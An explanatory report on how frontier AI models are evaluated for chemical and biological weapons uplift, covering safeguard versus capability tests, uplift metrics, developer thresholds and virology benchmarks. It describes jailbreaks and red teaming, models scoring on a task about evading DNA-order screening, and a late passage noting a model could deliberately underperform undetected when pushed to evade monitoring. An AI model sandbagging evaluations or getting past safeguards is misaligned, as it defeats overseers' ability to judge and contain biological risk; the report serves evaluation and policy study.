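# Chemical and Biological Misuse Evaluations of Frontier AI Models

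## The agents, the models and the two questions the tests ask

Chemical and biological misuse evaluations test whether an AI model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and whether the protections around the model would block that help. They cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose language models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. The companies that build the models do much of the testing. Government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and outside research groups also run tests. The usual label for the weapons is CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), though most public results are about biology.

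These models are generalists that learned virology from the same papers, books and online discussion as every other subject. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains why they are still a concern. Anyone can search the internet, but much of what they find is contradictory or misleading, and a website cannot help when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong. A good enough model might sort out the reliable information and then act as an assistant, even supplying some tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people normally learn by doing. Anthropic considers this a low-probability, high-impact scenario and acknowledges that its own staff disagree about the size of the risk.

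### Three agents and two treaties

Sarin is a nerve agent, a chemical that disrupts the signals between nerves and muscles and can kill by stopping breathing. The cult Aum Shinrikyo released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people and sending thousands to hospital. VX is a deadlier nerve agent, which assassins used in 2017 to kill Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader. Smallpox is a contagious viral disease that killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, and the only declared stocks of the virus are in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia.

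The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, holding or using chemical weapons. Sarin and VX are on its strictest list, Schedule 1, and an inspectorate in The Hague checks that states comply. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, which would include smallpox used as a weapon. It has no list of agents and no inspectors. Whether work is lawful under it depends on the purpose, so the same work on a virus can be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons programme. Developers of AI models face the same difficulty, because a weapon-maker and a vaccine researcher would ask many of the same questions about biology.

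These three names turn up often in tests and headlines partly, it seems, because they need no explaining. A request for help making sarin is plainly a request for help with a weapon, so it is a convenient test of whether a model refuses, and readers recognise the word. The three agents are also known threats, rather than new ones that somebody would have to invent, and the lower danger thresholds of both OpenAI and Anthropic cover known threats. But it is hard to judge how useful an answer is from the name of the agent, because a model that "talked about sarin" may have repeated an encyclopedia entry.

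### Capability and safeguards

A capability evaluation tests whether a model could give harmful help if nothing stopped it, usually with the model's protections reduced or off. A safeguard evaluation tests whether a deployed model's protections stop users, including determined ones, from getting harmful help.

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving such help. The most familiar is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline. Another is the classifier, a separate AI system that scans requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Developers combine safeguards. An October 2024 plan, listed among the policy updates in Anthropic (2026), had four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of the model's answers, and a rapid response to newly found ways around the other layers.

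A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Most jailbreaks are narrow and may work on one question but fail on the next. Developers most fear a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a domain, because making a weapon requires answers to many questions. A universal jailbreak could also spread. In the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risk, Anthropic says its main worry is large numbers of users having access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to lead to this than theft of the model. To find such faults before an attacker does, developers use red teaming, which means authorised attempts to make a system fail.

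News reports often run capability and safeguards together, and the two can come apart in either direction:

| | Safeguards hold | Safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| **The model could add little** | Little danger. The safeguards may still get in the way of legitimate science. | A real jailbreak and perhaps a headline, but the user learns little that a search would not have turned up. |
| **The model could add a lot** | The danger is there but out of reach, for as long as the safeguards keep working. | The user gets serious help. This is the outcome developers most want to prevent. |

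A capability evaluation determines a model's row in the table, and a safeguard evaluation determines its column. Neither result is much use alone now, but for years the capability result was enough to justify releasing a model. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release. Developers no longer make that argument about their best models. They now treat them as having dangerous capabilities (the lower row), if only as a precaution, so the case for release depends on the safeguards.

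*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) addresses the two questions separately for a single model. SecureBio, an outside evaluator of biological risk, tested OpenAI's newest flagship before its release in November 2026. It had access to several variants of the model: one with no biological safeguards, one with the classifiers off but the refusal training in place, and others with the full safeguards that the public would get. The variant with its classifiers off scored about 61% on a test of difficult virology questions, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio excluded refused questions from that score and warned that it does not show how much help a user would get with the production safeguards in place.

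The safeguard results were far less stable. On one set of hazardous requests, the variant with classifiers off refused only 2.1% of the time, while earlier pre-release models had refused every time under the same condition. The variants with full safeguards refused everything. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without classifiers. The virology score alone would not have revealed the fault, because the model's knowledge of virology had barely changed. Testing only the finished product would also have missed it, because the classifiers blocked the requests that the model itself failed to refuse.

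The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Cisco researchers tested 15 models from five developers and got past their restrictions in between 8% and 88% of attempts. It also reports that OpenAI rates its recent models "High" for biological and chemical risk. The Cisco figures measure how well safeguards hold, and don't show whether anything the researchers obtained would have helped a person make a weapon. OpenAI's rating is about capability, and would stand even if no jailbreak ever worked. The article also says that biology and terrorism experts judged some real users' conversations with ChatGPT to be dangerously accurate. This is more relevant to whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but accurate information does not necessarily provide uplift, which is the improvement over what the person could have done without the model.

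The two kinds of test can also interfere with each other. If a model refuses a question during a capability evaluation, the refusal looks like ignorance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 63% on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, well below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score was 90%. The second figure is deliberately an upper bound, and the true score presumably lies between the two, but the gap is wide enough to change whether the model beats the baseline. Safeguard tests have a similar weakness. The jailbreak tests in the same document target the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in production, so a successful jailbreak there defeats only one layer of protection.

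### How danger thresholds govern release

A safety framework is a developer's public account of which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. It sets a threshold below which a model can be released with ordinary protections and above which stronger ones must be in place.

Anthropic made the best-known use of this mechanism in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough from the thresholds, or if the model had crossed one and Anthropic had added a stronger package of safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), and checked that no further safeguards were needed. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 because, it later wrote, it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would uplift people with basic STEM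 backgrounds who tried to develop CBRN weapons, though it had not shown that the model crossed the threshold. The protections included classifiers that block a narrow class of harmful information.

OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It was the company's first product with a High rating in this area. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and was taking a precautionary approach. Fortune (2025) reported that the rating "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, which is how the threshold is defined rather than what OpenAI had found. In both landmark decisions, the company acted because it could not prove its model was safe, without proof that it was dangerous. That seems sensible given how much harm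 a mistake could do, but it makes the rating weak evidence that a novice could succeed. A novice would also need laboratories and sensitive materials, and OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* notes that access to them is still a barrier, though not an absolute one.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model is rated High if it gives "novice" actors, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model is rated Critical, the next level up, if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or could carry out the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.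 The framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections.

In 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law. Tiers 2 and 3 of the framework repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word. OpenAI has given the High rating to its recent main models, including GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same for both GPT-6.2 models. GPT-6 Astra exceeded the company's indicative thresholds on three of the four tests for High and on none of the tests for Critical. OpenAI still calls the High rating precautionary and says that further laboratory studies could change it.

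Anthropic's policy has changed much more. The company rewrote it in February 2026, and version 3.4 has applied since July. The policy now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The upper one, which Anthropic reworded in May 2026, covers models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

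Anthropic still uses the name ASL-3 for the protections it has in place, which it promises to maintain or improve. For more capable models, it no longer lists required controls in advance. Instead, it describes what a developer should be able to argue convincingly, for instance that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. The previous policy committed the company to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a careful developer who pauses while others continue may leave the world less safe. That may be right, but the change makes it harder to hold the company to its policy, because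 an outsider can check a list of controls more easily than the strength of an argument.

### Why biology comes before chemistry

OpenAI's threshold covers biological and chemical threats together, but the company tests mainly for biology and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. It says it does this because the worst biological attack would be worse than the worst chemical one. Anthropic also began with biology, explaining that a virus can spread far beyond its first target, whereas the effects of most other weapons stay local. It adds that advances in biotechnology have lowered some of the material barriers that used to protect against biological attack, so know-how now matters more.

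Developers' definitions of severe harm have the same effect. The *Preparedness Framework* defines it as thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The death toll of the Tokyo subway attack was below both thresholds.

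Risk also depends on likelihood, and chemical attacks may be likelier than biological ones. Aum Shinrikyo tried both kinds of weapon, but it killed people with sarin. An attack that is smaller but easier to carry out could deserve more testing than it now gets. The four scored tests behind GPT-6 Astra's High rating are all about biology: two on troubleshooting laboratory protocols, one on virology and one on tacit knowledge in making biological threats. Although the rating's name includes "chemical", none of the four scores measures how much the model could help someone who wanted sarin or VX.

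## What counts as uplift

Uplift is the difference between what a person can do with a model and what the same person could have done without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses public tools alone as the baseline, and counts help with planning an attack as well as with carrying it out. A transcript of a model's answers isn't enough to measure uplift, because it doesn't show what the person could have done without the model. The baseline usually comes from a control group, since a tester can't watch the same person make the same first attempt both with and without the model.

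### Two measures

Call p(with model) the probability that a person succeeds at a harmful task with the model's help, and p(baseline) the probability that they succeed without it. There are two natural ways to compare them:

- absolute uplift = p(with model) − p(baseline)
- relative uplift = p(with model) ÷ p(baseline)

The two can give very different impressions. In this invented example, a model makes success five times as likely on each of two tasks:

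| | Baseline | With model | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harder task** | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5× | 0.4 percentage points | 4 |
| **Easier task** | 10% | 50% | 5× | 40 percentage points | 400 |

Either row could be described as "fivefold uplift." The ratio doesn't show the starting point, and five times almost nothing may still be almost nothing. But the absolute difference leaves out the proportional change, so a rise of 0.4 percentage points looks negligible even though success is five times as likely. Those four extra successes per thousand attempts would be terrible if each one started an epidemic.

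Neither measure includes how many people try or how much harm a success does. Expected extra harm is the absolute uplift multiplied by both. With 50 attempts, the harder task yields 0.2 extra successes on average and the easier one yields 20. This assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, though a helpful model might encourage more people to try. Absolute uplift therefore seems a better guide than the ratio for release decisions. The ratio is still useful when nobody knows the baseline well, since a tester who doesn't know how likely the whole attack was to succeed may still be able to show that a model makes one step several times more likely to work.

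Uplift ratios also have a ceiling when the score has a maximum. In a trial that scored written plans, Anthropic set fivefold uplift as the threshold at which Claude Opus 4 would pose significant additional risk. The baseline score with only the internet was 25%, and *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) pointed out that five times 25% is 125%. Anthropic did not specify the range of the scale. If it stopped at 100%, a model that gave everyone a perfect plan would have had fourfold uplift, which is below the threshold.

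### Whose uplift, and over what

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a paper from the developers' industry body, treats the convergence on a "non-expert uplift" threshold as an emerging consensus. But the developers agree more on the phrase than on its content. Put Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* beside the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, and almost every term differs:

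| Developer | Who gets the help | Compared with what | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance that enables them to create a known threat |
| Anthropic (lower threshold) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | "Significantly help" them make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon |
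| Anthropic (upper threshold) | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 | Replace scarce world-leading specialists |
| Google | Low to medium resourced actors | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Amazon | People who are not subject experts | Other public research and tools | "Material uplift" that lets them "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon |
| Meta | High- and low-skill actors, state and non-state | Textbooks, internet and existing AI | "Substantially contribute" to a threat scenario |

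A new biology graduate fits Anthropic's lower threshold. Gupta and colleagues, who tested a model for Amazon, would have excluded the same graduate from their biological group because they wanted people with at least one relevant college course but no completed degree in the field. Google sorts actors by their resources and does not specify their training.

Gupta and colleagues give reasons for both limits. They argue that people with no training could not act on a model's guidance and would face barriers at every stage. Highly trained people could already plan an attack, so testing them would not show whether a model enables anyone new. The argument about untrained people gets weaker as models get better at teaching beginners. The argument about experts is a fair reason to study non-experts. However, Gupta and colleagues also claim that including experts would inflate the measured effect,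 which seems wrong for a controlled trial. The experts' existing skill would be present in both groups and cancel out, and if anything, their high baseline would leave less room to improve.

Uplift to teams needs to be assessed separately from uplift to novices. The team in Anthropic's upper threshold might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, but lack specialists of whom there may be only a few hundred worldwide. It can already do most of the laboratory work but is missing one scarce kind of judgement. A model that supplied that judgement could help the team a great deal while adding little for a novice, who would fail at something more basic. A trial with novices therefore provides little evidence about the danger from teams, even if it finds low uplift.

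The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of user. Amazon asks for uplift beyond other public research or tools. On a plain reading, that could include a rival's chatbot, although Gupta and colleagues gave their control group a traditional search engine. They quote Meta's baseline as "textbooks, internet, existing AI". A new model that matched a free rival would therefore add nothing by Meta's standard, but perhaps a great deal by OpenAI's, which uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline.

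Finally, a tester has to decide which part of a weapons effort to measure. OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages, from first idea to release, and Anthropic's and Amazon's thresholds extend as far as deployment. Many tests cover only the planning. But an attack succeeds only if every stage does, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a model raises a person's chance of producing a sound plan from 20% to 80%, while their chance of carrying out a sound plan stays at 1%. A planning test would show an uplift of 60 percentage points. The chance of a successful attack would rise from 0.2% to 0.8%, which is still a fourfold increase but only 0.6 percentage points. A planning test can also understate uplift, if the model would help most later, when something went wrong in the laboratory.

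### How much is material

These thresholds depend on the words "meaningful", "significantly", "material" and "substantially", none of which is quantified in the wording above. A developer could avoid such words by setting a limit on risk itself, combining likelihood and severity in one figure. The Frontier Model Forum considers this the most direct approach but hard to apply reliably, because estimates of future risk are so uncertain.

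For their trial, Gupta and colleagues counted an effect as material if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the measure's range. This rule and Anthropic's fivefold test can give opposite results. On a scale from 0 to 100%, a rise from 25% to 60% easily meets the 10% rule but is only a 2.4-fold increase, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is fivefold but falls far short of the 10% rule. The 10% rule also applies equally to a mark for technical accuracy and to an expert's estimate of the probability of mass casualties. A nine-point rise in that estimate would be alarming but would not count as material.

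Statistical significance does not measure the size of an effect. A huge trial can detect a trivial effect, and a small trial can miss a serious one. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 20 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 50%. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, it needs about 3,000 in each group. The largest study in Gupta and colleagues' comparison of the field is their own, with 527 participants spread over four kinds of weapon. Trials of this size cannot directly detect the small absolute increases that could matter most for a catastrophe. Testers therefore have to measure larger effects on easier tasks and extrapolate, and much of the disagreement is about the extrapolation.

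### Why alarming text is not yet uplift

An alarming answer from a model may not bring the reader any closer to a weapon. The answer may be wrong, and novices are the least able to notice. It may repeat what a search would have found. Or it may be accurate and hard to find elsewhere, but useless to someone who lacks the tacit knowledge, equipment or materials to act on it.

The lowest of the three CBRN risk tiers in OpenAI's newer framework covers models that offer minimal advantage over public sources, or minor uplift, and its examples include "step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters." For the middle tier, OpenAI looks for help that resembles talking to an expert, that a non-specialist would struggle to find elsewhere, and that leads to successful troubleshooting. The trial by Gupta and colleagues also shows a gap between instruction quality and uplift. Experts gave 69%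 of the model-assisted chemical plans an expert-level rating for instruction, but the study found no material uplift for chemical weapons.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, some people who had jailbroken it believed that its answers would make sarin materially easier to produce. *We Need a Baseline for LLM-Aided Experiments*, a forum post from the time, objected that nobody could know, because testers had categorized the dangerous information that models give out but had not measured how useful it would be to an amateur. The post proposed giving untrained people a model, a budget and a harmless laboratory task, then recording how often they succeeded. Measuring uplift would also require a group without a model, which the post did not include. A commenter overstated Anthropic's work by replying that it had already done exactly this for biology. Anthropic's main trials graded written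 plans, and its laboratory pilot had eight participants.

A good argument for counting help with public information as uplift is that such information can be hard to use. Anthropic's case for taking biorisk seriously rests partly on a model's ability to sort reliable sources from misleading ones and to help when a procedure fails. Suppose a task depends on ten public facts, and a novice with a search engine picks the right version of each one 80% of the time. If the choices are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is about 11%. A model that raises the figure for each fact to 95% raises the overall chance to about 60%, without revealing anything secret. Anthropic reported that, in its trials, plans written with Claude's help contained substantially fewer critical failures than plans written with the internet alone, which is consistent with this argument. OpenAI, by contrast, lists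 gathering public information within a field as an example of its lowest tier.

Troubleshooting is even harder to judge from a transcript, because a short, routine exchange about why a step failed might help a struggling novice more than pages of instructions that look dangerous.

How much such help matters depends on what other obstacles the novice faces. Ho and Berg discuss sceptics' objections that laboratory work requires hands-on skill and well-equipped facilities, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg think the objection about skill may be somewhat overstated, because some tacit knowledge isn't physical and expert virologists do not single out manual skill as the main obstacle. They also note that quite a lot of people already have access to suitable facilities. Both replies are reasonable, but they only weaken the objections. Someone with no laboratory may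 still get almost no uplift from an excellent answer.

### The moving baseline

A model's uplift depends on what it is compared with, so it can change as other models improve, even if the model itself stays the same. Suppose that a person with a search engine has a 1% chance of success, and that five developers release models in turn, each raising that chance by one percentage point, to 6% by the fifth release. The fifth model provides five points of uplift over search (a sixfold increase) but only one point over the fourth model (a 1.2-fold increase). If each developer compared its model with the best tool already available, each could truthfully report a small effect, and none would cross a materiality threshold of two points, even though the total risk had grown sixfold.

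Fixed baselines, such as OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, prevent this, but they get harder to test against every year because many participants have already used chatbots for years. Gupta and colleagues tried to balance their groups for previous experience with language models. A fixed baseline will also eventually flag ordinary models, and a developer cannot use it to judge whether holding one of them back would make any difference.

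A government that wants to know how much danger AI has added since 2021 needs the fixed baseline, while a developer that wants to know what one release will change needs to compare it with today's models. A small increase over today's models doesn't show that the total danger is small.

### "Others can do it too"

Some developers appeal to the moving baseline, arguing that holding back a model protects nobody if an attacker could get the same help from a rival's less protected one. Google says the extra risk from releasing its own model is probably low when other public models are similarly capable and have few protections. Anthropic calls this reasoning "marginal risk analysis" and used the baseline argument itself in June 2026, in the dispute over its model Claude Fable 5.

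The argument holds if the rival model is as useful to the same kind of user, at least as easy to misuse, and likely to stay available. These conditions are hard to establish. Ho and Berg observe that outsiders rarely know how one company's model would do on another company's tests, except for public benchmarks on which the best models already score near the top. Rival models are also not perfect substitutes, because an attacker with two models to try has two chances of finding a jailbreak.

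A more serious problem appears when every developer uses the argument. Suppose two companies offer equally capable and equally unprotected models, and access to either one raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 5%. If one company withdraws its model, the chance is still 5%, so each can show that its own marginal risk is zero. If both withdraw, the chance falls to 1%, so together they add four percentage points of risk that neither company's calculation includes.

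Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, the predecessor of its current policy, asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Taken literally, this test can never apply to either of two equally capable models, because the other could provide the same help. Meta's current policy asks whether a model would "substantially contribute", and both models could meet that test.

OpenAI allows itself to use the argument only under certain conditions. Before relaxing its safeguards in response to a rival, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. If two companies followed this rule, neither could use the other's safeguards to justify weaker ones, but a careless third company could still lead both to weaken their safeguards to just above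 its own level. Google counts rivals' weaker safeguards as one factor among several and attaches no similar conditions, though it acknowledges that some protections benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

Anthropic relies more on disclosure and internal approval. If it finds that the industry's absolute risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it promises to explain how its models and protections compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When its small share plays a major role in the decision, both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees, must approve.

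Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks are unavoidable for a company acting alone, but much less so for a regulator with authority over every developer. Anthropic says the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough.

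## Testing what a model knows and can do without its safeguards

Measuring uplift directly takes volunteers and a control group. Testing the model on its own is much cheaper. Most published tests of this kind are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with set scoring rules, so a tester can run the same one on every new model. Ho and Berg, who surveyed eight developers for the research group Epoch AI in June 2025, found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

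### How a question set works

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. Dozens of virologists contributed to its 322 questions, which are requests for help with laboratory experiments and often include an image. The questions are meant to be practical and impossible to look up. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that troubleshooting draws on knowledge that researchers pick up in lab meetings and hallway conversations. The test leaves out overtly hazardous material, so it measures skills that weapon-makers and ordinary virologists would both use.

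To set a comparison score, the test's makers gave virologists questions from their own specialities and let them use the internet. The virologists averaged only 22.1%, partly because a test-taker has to select every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones. The questions are also so specialised that, according to Ho and Berg, they approach the limits of what experts agree on. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a forum post announcing the test, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own fields.

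| Test-taker | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists with internet access | 2025 | 22.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release version) | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% |

Small changes to a test can affect scores as much as a new model does. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that OpenAI's report on o3 used an easier version of the VCT, in which the model picks a single correct answer. On that version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. On the harder version, SecureBio measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. When Anthropic updated its VCT software in 2026, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order. Anthropic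 didn't consider the differences between the two models meaningful, and gaps of a few points between recent models probably aren't.

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers everyday biological research, such as interpreting figures and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg think it is much less informative about misuse than the VCT. Its protocol questions use published protocols with errors added, and an attacker could use the correct versions instead.

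Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade automatically, while open-ended answers are closer to real use but need someone to judge them. The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark is a set of 1,010 open-ended prompts about the whole course of an attack, including the non-biological parts. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, describe a pilot on an open model that they chose not to name. They objected that most benchmarks check whether answers are right but not whether a search engine could have supplied them, so they looked for prompts that ordinary search tools could not answer.

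The benchmark has no answer key, so fifteen specialists in microbiology, biosecurity and terrorist operations graded the answers. The team first removed refusals and nonsense, such as replies about Brussels sprouts to questions about a bacterium with a similar name, which left 942 answers. Each specialist rated 200 to 400 of them for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger to the public, and how likely an ordinary user would be to accept the answer. These ratings are more informative than a single percentage, but a developer that releases a model every few weeks could hardly assemble 15 experts each time.

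A cheaper way to grade open answers is to use other AI models. SecureBio's World-Class Biology benchmark has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, each with a list of what the answer must and must not contain. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a jury of AI models to grade the answers of Beam and 12 open models, and ran each benchmark three times. AI grading makes it possible to compare many developers' models under the same conditions, but any grading mistakes affect the scores.

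### Why testers turn the safeguards off

Refusals can be mistaken for ignorance, so testers often ask the developer to switch off the classifiers, but the model may still refuse because of its training. Testers can then leave refused questions out of the score, but this can make the score misleading. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions about high-concern human pathogens and did very well on the rest, which may have been easier.

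The cleanest solution is to test a "helpful-only" model, a variant meant not to refuse. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version intended for release refused a task on evading the safety screening of DNA orders. The helpful-only variant set a new record on it, using a known method that SecureBio considered inconvenient in practice. A tester with access only to the release version would have missed this ability. Anthropic's helpful-only variant of Claude Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic judged that this did not affect its conclusions.

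### Agent tasks

A model with access to software tools can act as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three such tasks. Each model attempted each task ten times, and software checked the results against fixed criteria.

| Type of task | Expert submissions | Mean expert score (maximum 1) | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 12 | 0.33 | Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly on every run |
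| Evading the screening of DNA orders | 13 | 0.22 | Weakest results; three models refused every attempt |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 9 | 0.20 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored perfectly on every run |

The experts had a PhD or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of Python programming experience. They earned $200 per task, had up to five hours for each and could not use AI. They spent 175 hours in total, or about five hours per submission, so most seem to have used all the time they had. They might have done better with more time or a stronger motive.

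Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on every task. But on the screening task, three models refused every attempt and a fourth refused more than 90%, so the claim for that task depends mainly on the other four. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* adds that the experts lagged most consistently in coding, so a model could beat a biologist on this benchmark by being the better programmer. SecureBio suggests that the screening task, where the experts came closest to the models, may be the more relevant one for biosecurity because it depends more on biological creativity.

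The team also checked whether success on a computer carried over to a laboratory. In June 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a robot to carry out a routine, harmless DNA assembly with a commercial kit. A human assistant described the set-up, supplied photographs and passed error messages back to the model. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts worked. The model did better than it had in simulation, perhaps because the assistant kept returning errors until the program ran, whereas in simulation the model did not always check its own work. The experiment shows that at least one of the benchmark's skills works in a real laboratory, but the robot handled the liquids, so the result doesn't show whether a novice could have done the same work by hand.

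### SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters, but the models could still refuse. SecureBio ran four question sets on the later version, which scored 52.0% on the VCT, 56.2% on molecular biology methods, 64.7% on high-concern human pathogens and 53.2% on World-Class Biology. It outscored every human expert on all four sets, except one expert who had answered only two World-Class Biology questions.

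The agent tasks were less conclusive. On ABC-Bench, the checkpoint matched or beat GPT-5.4 and outperformed the median expert, but it set no records. A second set of tasks involved designing proteins with specialised AI tools. The checkpoint refused so much of this set that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest. Some of the refusals were also only partial. On one task, the model declined in every run but still earned points, because it went on to offer an "alternative" that answered much of the original request. Either scoring such runs as zero or excluding them understates what the model can do.

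Three SecureBio scientists also spent about 22 hours talking with the two checkpoints. In one test, the model proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished follow-up study. It also misread a paper and did not correct the mistake until a scientist pointed it out. SecureBio concluded that the model probably helped novices less because it discussed dangerous topics only in general terms, but that experienced people might still get useful direction from it. This seems plausible, but it rests on the judgement of three experts, without a control group.

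By June, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 68% on World-Class Biology, about nine points above GPT-5.5 according to SecureBio. That implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5, six points higher than the April checkpoint's. Either the model or the test conditions had changed, so a pre-release score may not apply to the released model.

### What a low score rules out

Ho and Berg treat low benchmark scores as reassuring but high scores as highly ambiguous evidence of danger. Low scores are reassuring because someone who needs expert troubleshooting will not get it from a model that fails a good troubleshooting test. If the model passes, the person may still lack a laboratory, materials or practical skill.

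To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that 95% of dangerous models and half of harmless ones would pass a certain benchmark. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 2%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 32%. Now suppose that models improve until 95% of harmless ones also pass. The chance then stays at 20% whatever the result, so the benchmark no longer helps determine whether a model is dangerous.

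When a model's scores are too high to rule out dangerous capabilities, developers add safeguards as a precaution, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High, including the fastest and cheapest.

A low score is reassuring only if the test measured the model's full ability. Poor prompting or too little computing time can hide an ability, and so can deliberate underperformance by the model. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This doesn't show that the model would do so without that pressure, but it makes low scores from very capable models harder to trust.

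### When every new model passes

A benchmark is saturated when models score so well that it no longer separates them. Ho and Berg found that most public biology benchmarks were saturated by mid-2025. Anthropic had also called the VCT saturated because its models had passed the expert score. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score on record was only 43.8%. They were right that the test could still measure progress. But once models had beaten the experts, evaluators could no longer use it to rule out expert-level help, which is the main reason to use it in safety decisions.

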